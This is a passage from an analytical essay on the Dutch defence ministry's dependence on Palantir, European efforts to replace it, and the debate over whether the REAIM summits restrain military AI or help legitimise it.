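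Another member, Dassen of the Volt party, asked how dependent the ministry was on Palantir. Boswijk (2026), in *Schriftelijke beantwoording vragen commissiedebat materieel van 3 juni 2026*, replied that Palantir dominated the market, that its products fitted the needs of military users "seamlessly", and that the armed forces used them in specific, limited places, partly to work with NATO. He gave no figures for cost or number of users. He also wrote that a "two-track" policy had been in force since the previous week, the week of Jagtenberg's question. The timing suggests that public pressure played a part, although the ministry may have been preparing the policy for longer.

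Ministerie van Defensie's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Defensie* (2026), dated 29 June, sets out the two tracks. The main one is a European decision-support system, and the ministry expects a basic version to be working by mid-2028. It was discussing joint development with Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Norway, and was still working out the size of the investment. In the meantime the armed forces would keep using Palantir, which Boswijk called "crucial", and then phase it out gradually.

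Boswijk listed three safeguards for using Palantir responsibly until then:

- Only Palantir employees with Dutch nationality and a security clearance may enter the network.
- All data stay under Dutch control in the ministry's own private cloud.
- Palantir's staff take no part in operations or exercises and see only metadata, such as catalogue information, records of where data came from, and usage statistics.

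These restrictions rule out much of the close work between company engineers and soldiers that Hoijtink and van der Kist describe in the United States. Keeping the data at home should also make them easier to move later. The restrictions show that a small customer can get Palantir to accept conditions.

But all three are about secrecy and national control. None deals with the main concerns of the REAIM documents: how often the software is wrong, how much time a commander has to question its advice, and who answers for a mistake. The ministry may cover these points elsewhere, since Boswijk also mentioned a wider package of operational, contractual and technical safeguards. Still, the government that started REAIM did not mention it when it had to explain to parliament what responsible use of Palantir meant.

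### Whether the Netherlands can leave

Parliament has pushed for a firmer deadline. In July, Dassen proposed ending all use of Palantir within two years (*Motie van het lid Dassen*, 2026). In October, Jagtenberg and Struijs asked for a concrete timeline for an alternative (*Motie van het lid Jagtenberg c.s. over een concrete tijdlijn*, 2026). The ministry kept its mid-2028 target but would not set a date for ending its relationship with Palantir (The Hague Insider, *Netherlands aims to replace Palantir with sovereign military AI system by 2028*, 2026).

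In late October, Boswijk spoke to members of parliament about having an alternative to Palantir's software before the end of 2028 and explained the difficulty. Monterie (2026) reported in *Nederlandse leger vervangt over twee jaar Palantir* that he had found suppliers who could replace parts of the software, but that these parts did not yet work together as one system. Integrating them would take the most time, and he could not promise that the new system would perform better.

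The ministry's record with large computer projects is poor. According to Monterie, its IT renewal programme, GrIT, is at least three years late and has cost €3 billion so far, with only two of its 42 parts finished. A European decision-support system that also depends on agreement between several governments could easily be late.

The Netherlands would rather leave Palantir and cannot do so yet, which looks like lock-in. But Boswijk attributes this to Palantir having the best product and nobody else offering a complete one. Those reasons have little to do with the cost of moving Dutch data and applications. They are closer to an ordinary lack of competition, which a good rival could end. After sixteen years, the Dutch also still describe their use as limited, so the platform has spread through the armed forces more slowly than the essay might suggest.

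NATO is a better example of what Hoijtink and van der Kist mean. Its version of Palantir's Maven platform was fully operational by July 2026, according to Kort.news. The more allies use it, the more each of them loses by staying out, and the Netherlands cannot end this dependence by itself. The Dutch were still evaluating Maven in July. In October, Dassen (2026) asked in *Het FTM-artikel 'Palantir heeft ‘gevaarlijke’ grip op cruciale Europese infrastructuur'* whether the ministry had long been running a pilot with a view to buying Maven and, if so, why it had not told parliament. If the ministry bought Maven while planning to leave Palantir, that would be strong evidence for Hoijtink's argument.

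### What other European countries have done

Other governments have turned Palantir down. An investigation by European journalists, led by the Dutch outlet Follow the Money, found that the company holds €1.4 billion of contracts in Europe (Cadwalladr and Brommersma 2026, *‘A new kind of power’*). Switzerland's armed forces repeatedly rejected its software on security grounds. Denmark dropped a major purchase when talks were far advanced, after Donald Trump's threats against Greenland. These cases show that a state can refuse Palantir's software, but they are weak evidence about whether a state can stop using it, because neither country was giving up a system it already relied on.

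Spain's decision not to renew its only contract with Palantir is more relevant. So is a Politico report, cited in The Star's *Palantir faces growing continental backlash* (2026), that Germany's domestic intelligence agency chose the French company ChapsVision to replace Palantir. France's intelligence service has also stopped using Palantir, according to Kort.news. An intelligence agency can change its software without asking its allies to do the same, so leaving Palantir may be easier for it than for an army that has to fight alongside other NATO members.

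Poland, by contrast, signed a letter of intent with Palantir in October 2025, though it was still looking at European rivals the following June, according to The Star. *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that by December 2026 the country had awarded the company a $300 million contract covering every branch of its armed forces. Some government and military officials say Europe has no exact equivalent with Palantir's scale and operational experience, according to The Jerusalem Post's *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*. Karp has accused European officials of recklessness for turning away from American technology, according to *Palantir’s clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty* (Oren, 2026).

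Governments that stay may not have much influence over the product. Palantir expects more than $8 billion in revenue this year, and in *Armies, healthcare systems and intelligence services*, Grasso (2026) calls Europe "a drop in the ocean" for its business. Karp told shareholders in August that growth there "sucks". Palantir can accept Dutch rules about who enters the network, which are easy for it to follow, and still refuse to redesign its software for one small customer.

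An army that switched to a European supplier could become just as dependent on it. ChapsVision has bought 29 firms to build its main data platform, according to The Star, and expects to keep growing through acquisitions. Hoijtink and van der Kist criticise the American companies for the same strategy. A European supplier would still answer to European law, which is a real gain for a ministry worried about Washington.

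The Dutch defence ministry may also be taking on another American supplier, Anduril, while it tries to leave Palantir. On 16 November, Jagtenberg and Boujdaini (2026), in *Het artikel ‘Na Palantir gaat Defensie opnieuw in zee met een controversieel*, asked where the armed forces were using Anduril's software and other products, and whether the ministry planned to use more of them.

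## Does the language of "responsible AI" restrain military use or ease it?

Making suppliers follow the REAIM principles is worthwhile only if the principles restrain someone. Some critics doubt that they do and argue that the word "responsible" mainly makes military AI easier to accept. Defenders of the summits reply that before 2023 governments had no shared text on most military uses of AI and that a weak text is a place to start.

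### The argument that the summits legitimise military AI

Few critics set out the whole argument. Pieced together from several of them, it has four premises:

- Talk of "responsible" use takes it as settled that armies will adopt AI, and leaves open only how they do it.
- The summit documents bind no one.
- Governments that endorse them, and companies that appear at the summits, gain cover because they seem to be dealing with the problem.
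- The summits draw effort away from a treaty.

If all four hold, the summits make it easier for armies to use AI and harder for anyone to stop them.

The fullest version of the argument is in Opinio Juris' *‘Responsible AI’ in the Military Domain* (2023), a post based on the regulation panel at Hoijtink's session in The Hague. According to the post, the usual reasoning was that military AI is here to stay, so governments must find responsible ways to use it. Elke Schwarz, a scholar of military technology, objected at the summit that responsibility should also mean considering when not to use AI, especially in decisions about life and death. The post also argues that the concept is so vague that each state can decide what counts as responsible, which lets states that don't want legal rules point to their own voluntary declarations.

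The vagueness was evident in remarks at the summit. Courthouse News reported that Jörg Vollmer, a retired German general, said a human always has to make the decision and then added that "there are exceptions".

Dorsey's 2023 criticism was narrower. She said the Call to Action was unenforceable and obscured the way to a treaty, but she did not accuse the endorsers of seeking cover. Rights groups were harsher. The campaign Stop Killer Robots told Gizmodo that the text gave a "vague and incorrect vision" of military AI, and the Australian group Safe Ground called the summit a missed opportunity. Some of the angriest comments that week, including one from Human Rights Watch about "flawed political declarations", were about the separate US declaration, so they shouldn't count as criticism of REAIM.

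Just Security's *Artificial Urgency* (2026) objects to the hype at A Coruña, where speakers kept recommending "AI solutions" without explaining what these were or which problem they solved. Members of the opening panel suggested shortening military procurement so that armies could keep up. Just Security calls this a "fabricated fear of falling behind" and points out that procurement is slow partly because it takes time to check whether a system is safe and fit for use. This supports the claim that people at the summits treat adoption as settled. But Just Security also praises the Pathways to Action for its practical recommendations on testing, so the diplomats agreed to recommend more checks even though speakers were encouraging hurried buying.

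Nobody disputes that the documents are non-binding. The claim that endorsing them gives governments cover is the hardest to prove. It requires an example of a government using its endorsement to defend something it could not otherwise have defended, and none of these critics gives one.

### Which parts Hoijtink's work supports

Hoijtink does not appear to have made this argument about REAIM. Her published work supports some of its premises.

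In their 2025 essay, Hoijtink and van der Kist describe how technology companies spread the beliefs behind the boom in military AI: that the West must win an arms race with China, that enough data can predict events, and that war is a good place to test technology. If armies already hold these beliefs, adoption may well look settled before any summit begins. Hoijtink's work on the experimental way of warfare also supports this view.

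The essay also touches on the language of responsibility. The US military at first had reservations about depending on these companies, but Hoijtink and van der Kist think it has become more receptive to the companies' sales pitch that entrepreneurs and investors have a responsibility to defend democracy with technology. This is close to the claim about cover, but the companies mean a duty to build military technology, while responsibility in the REAIM summit documents means using it with care.

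The essay doesn't support the argument about a treaty, because Hoijtink and van der Kist neither call for one nor accuse REAIM of delaying it. Their sentence about REAIM is even hard to reconcile with the legitimation argument. They worry that states may be unable to align companies with the framework, and someone who thought the framework was only cover would have little reason to worry about that.

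### The case for the summits

In *What does global military AI governance need?*, Javadi and Onderco (2024) make the best case for REAIM as a first step. They concede it cannot set global rules, and they want the UN to take over eventually. But they argue that any future binding convention will need the participation of companies, engineers and rival powers, and that REAIM had begun to bring them together. The separate US declaration apparently surprised the hosts. Javadi and Onderco believe the Call to Action, which both the US and China endorsed, omits the declaration partly to keep China's support.

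They had already accepted the guiding principles on autonomous weapons in Geneva, but this agreement had a wider scope. Anyone who wants limits on decision-support software, whose use in Gaza worries Hoijtink, needs a forum that covers more than autonomous weapons.

Some defenders also doubt that a treaty could keep up with AI. Lauren Sanders, a researcher at the University of Queensland, told Courthouse News that AI changes too fast and moves too easily between civilian and military use. A Japanese system for sorting pastries, for example, was identifying cancer cells within a few years. She thought other restrictions, including export controls, might work better. Her objection is a good one against a treaty that lists banned technologies, but it is less convincing against one that requires human control over attacks, because that rule would not need rewriting whenever the software changed.

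Non-binding texts can still influence behaviour, as RSIS's *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) argues. It cites a public statement in 2024 by the US and Chinese leaders that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. The statement shows that rivals can make informal commitments without signing an agreement, but REAIM probably did little to bring it about, since China had declined to endorse the Blueprint for Action earlier that year. RSIS also warned that the Blueprint would achieve little unless governments paid to carry it out, and suggested working groups led by the co-hosts.

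### When not using AI is irresponsible

Meerveld and colleagues (2023) argue in *The irresponsibility of not using AI in the military* that the debate has focused too much on autonomous weapons and the risks of using AI to attack targets. AI can also support decisions at every other step of military planning, and they think armies cannot ignore these opportunities. They want the debate to consider the strengths and weaknesses of both machines and people.

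The comparison with people is fair, and critics who count only the machine's errors leave it incomplete. A tired officer who misreads a map can kill civilians too, and if software would have caught the mistake, the decision not to use it contributed to the harm.

But the argument depends on the software improving decisions in the conditions where the army will use it, and gives no reason to field a system before anyone knows whether it does. It also shows that the word "responsible" is broad enough to become a reason to adopt AI, as the critics predicted.

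Some governments reason in the same way. In 2025 Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands held five regional consultations on REAIM, facilitated by UNIDIR, the UN disarmament research institute. In *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, Afina reports a "fundamental misalignment" among the states that attended. Some wanted the discussions to focus on preventing AI from creating more lethal capabilities. Others thought the nature of modern war made developing and using military AI a responsible imperative, as long as it followed international law.

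### What the Global Commission concluded

GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025) was the most serious attempt to give the word some content. The commission set out three principles:

- Military AI must comply with international law, guided by widely shared ethical principles.
- Developers and armies must design and test systems in a structured way, so that humans keep ultimate responsibility for all critical decisions.
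- Institutions must give the people involved the training and tools they need to make informed decisions.

The commission's five core recommendations are more concrete. Governments should work out in detail which uses of AI are unlawful, and adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility and rigorous testing. They should also make a legally binding agreement to keep decisions on using nuclear weapons under human control. The commission also wanted a permanent international dialogue, which could build on a yearly REAIM meeting, and an expert network to help states that lack knowledge.

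Some people who had voiced doubts in 2023 worked on the report. Dorsey was an expert adviser and commented on drafts throughout. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had raised the need for binding rules at the first summit, was a commissioner. Their involvement suggests they thought the process was worth improving, but it doesn't show that they had dropped their objections. The commission states that the advisers are not responsible for its conclusions.

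The report partly answers Schwarz, because a list of unlawful uses would specify when armies should not use AI. It offers the treaty campaign much less, since none of its core recommendations is a general treaty on military AI. The commission proposes one binding rule, but it would also accept national policy declarations, which a later government could withdraw. The rule also has poor prospects, since every nuclear-armed state, according to RSIS, voted against or abstained on a 2025 UN resolution about AI and nuclear risks.

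Meerveld and Lindelauf (2025) wrote *Context is Everything*, a policy note for the commission on how responsibility depends on context. *Operationalising responsible AI in the military domain*, a paper from Tilburg University, concedes that a "problematic gap" remains between the principles and the norms that apply in military operations. This gap leaves developers and soldiers unsure what responsible use means in a particular operation.

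### What changed in the Dutch AI strategy

The Netherlands revised its defence AI strategy just after hosting the first summit, so it is an obvious place to look for an effect. The Dutch Ministry of Defence described the revision in an internal memo of 17 May 2023, *Nota Defensie Strategie Data Science en AI 2023-2027*.

Officials had submitted the strategy to the state secretary in October 2022, four months before the summit. In response to the minister's comments and to REAIM, they reorganised it to bring important themes forward and updated the passages on legal and policy frameworks for responsible use and the overview of cooperation with allies, research institutes and industry. After another briefing in April, they made small changes to the foreword and replaced some photographs.

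The memo mentions no system or use that the ministry dropped, delayed or restricted. Officials wrote that the new passages on legal frameworks brought the strategy closer to the report of the commission that investigated the LIMC data centre, so the scandal over the centre may have influenced the text as much as the summit did. They also told the ministers that the strategy overlapped with REAIM in substance but was otherwise not connected to its follow-up.

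The Dutch Ministry of Defence's published strategy, *Defensie Strategie Data Science en AI 2023-2027*, is mostly a plan to use more AI. The ministry lists five areas for investment, starting with unmanned autonomous systems and decision support. It wants to move from experiment to production faster, and says the pace of change calls for "learning by doing". It also wants to use AI responsibly within ethical and legal frameworks, and lists compliance with the law first among its shared challenges. The ministry planned further rules, centred on transparency and explainability, that officials could check.

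This fits the critics' account better than the defenders'. The summit affected how the ministry described responsible use, but there is no sign that it changed what the ministry wanted to buy. A single strategy is weak evidence, though, and the additional rules could still have restrained particular projects later.

Britain, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, has not become visibly more cautious either. Cole and Wilkinson (2026) write in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that its new government has "doubled down" on its AI ambitions.

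### What governments told UNIDIR

The consultations produced better evidence in the summits' favor. According to Afina, several participants said that the Call to Action and the Blueprint had informed their national policies. Participants also attributed the many African strategies on military AI that appeared in 2024 and 2025 to the earlier REAIM consultations. Countries that had no position gained a place to discuss one, and officials valued the chance to question companies directly.

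Participants also said that REAIM had informed legal reviews of new weapons. This matters more than informing a strategy, because a legal review can stop a weapon. The first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. RSIS cautions that only a few countries can conduct these reviews, and that AI software is harder to assess than a missile.

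These are the governments' own accounts, and Spain and South Korea, both summit hosts, funded the study. Afina attributes the effects to groups of participants and does not link them to any particular weapon. The effects still should not be dismissed, because a state with no policy on military AI may restrain itself more after writing one, and this would not show up as a cancelled project.

Some participants also openly described REAIM as a Western-led initiative and worried about double standards. They feared that states would apply a non-binding text only where it suited them. Several Latin American and Caribbean states applied the legitimation argument to the Blueprint's sentence on human control of nuclear weapons, objecting that it could legitimise the weapons themselves.

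A few states had joined online consultations on the Blueprint, while others first saw the text at the summit. Some needed approval from several ministries and could not get it in time, so a missing endorsement does not always mean that a government disagreed.

### The UN talks and the demand for a treaty

REAIM's clearest result is the UN's work on military AI. The General Assembly's 2024 resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI from states, companies and others. A 2025 resolution led to three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026, where groups such as Privacy International could raise human rights. On 30 October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, adopted a resolution providing for further dialogues in 2027 and 2028, according to SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026).

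RSIS regards these Dutch and South Korean resolutions as a way to bring REAIM's ideas to more states. That wider reach is a gain, but it does not yet restrain military use because, as SIPRI points out, governments in both processes still have to agree on what outcome they want.

SIPRI also makes the claim about cover more precise by warning of regulatory capture, in which companies that take part in policy talks gain undue influence over the rules. Governments insist that they alone make the decisions, but an official who relies on a company to explain the technology may not be able to judge the company's advice, even with formal power to reject it. Not all company advice is self-serving. At the first summit, the chief technology officer of the Swedish arms maker Saab asked governments for more guidance because humanitarian law was "not precise enough".

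The evidence that REAIM weakened the campaign for a treaty is mixed. About a week after the first summit, 33 Latin American and Caribbean states met in Costa Rica and called for a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. Spain endorsed their statement in March 2023 and hosted a REAIM summit three years later, so a government can support both a treaty and REAIM. In autumn 2026, after three REAIM summits, 163 states still backed a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

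Some small states told UNIDIR that they lacked the money and staff to follow every process and wanted to give priority to the UN. For them, another summit takes effort away from other talks. But the main obstacle to a treaty predates REAIM. States such as India, Israel and Russia opposed a combination of bans and regulations in the Geneva talks, where a single state can block agreement.

### Whether REAIM still matters after 2026

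In his speech to the summit in A Coruña, *Toespraak minister Brekelmans bij Roundtable REAIM* (2026), the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said REAIM was "alive, growing stronger, and here to stay". He pointed to the two earlier documents and the UN resolutions. He called it unacceptable to leave life-and-death decisions to machines without proper human control, but also said regulation "must be practical".

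Endorsements of REAIM fell in 2026, contrary to the claim that its support is growing. Its defenders' best argument from 2023, that Washington and Beijing had accepted the same text, no longer holds. Brekelmans called for a network of experts, which governments had left out of the Pathways to Action.

RSIS takes a more careful view. The fall in endorsements concerns it, but it thinks REAIM is still relevant because middle powers started it and can keep it going. It attributes some of the lost momentum to the summit's delay from 2025 to 2026 and to the United States' worsening relations with China and Europe. It thinks another summit may need to produce practical safeguards instead of another document. Kenya has since offered to host the next summit, so there will be another one.

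The summit texts have improved as support for them has fallen. Just Security attributes the absence of important states partly to the more specific measures, though no government has officially given its reasons. If that is right, it weakens both sides of the argument. The early agreement between Washington and Beijing committed them to little, as the critics suspected, but they would have had little reason to refuse a later text that offered only political cover. The US refusal may also have had little to do with the wording, since the Defense Department's strategy of January 2026 already favoured faster adoption and fewer procurement hurdles.

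### What evidence would separate the two views

The best evidence for the defenders would be a state that changed, delayed or dropped a system because of a REAIM commitment. One example would be a legal review that cited the Pathways to Action and limited where an army could use a targeting model. Another would be a ministry's refusal to sign a contract because the supplier would not accept its testing terms. A new strategy or training course would count for less, because a government can produce either without giving anything up.

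Equivalent evidence for the critics would be a government citing its endorsement to resist a ban, or to field a system that its own lawyers had held back. So would a supplier using its place at the summits to win a contract or weaken a rule.

Either kind of evidence will be hard to get. Armies keep many of their systems and procedures secret, and a ministry that tests its software thoroughly may have planned to do so anyway, so officials would have to publish the reasons for their decisions as well as the decisions. The Dutch decision-support system due in mid-2028 would be a good case to study, because the ministry is still designing it and the Netherlands has co-hosted all three summits. If the ministry published its testing requirements and what it did when the software failed them, outsiders could see whether the principles had restrained it.
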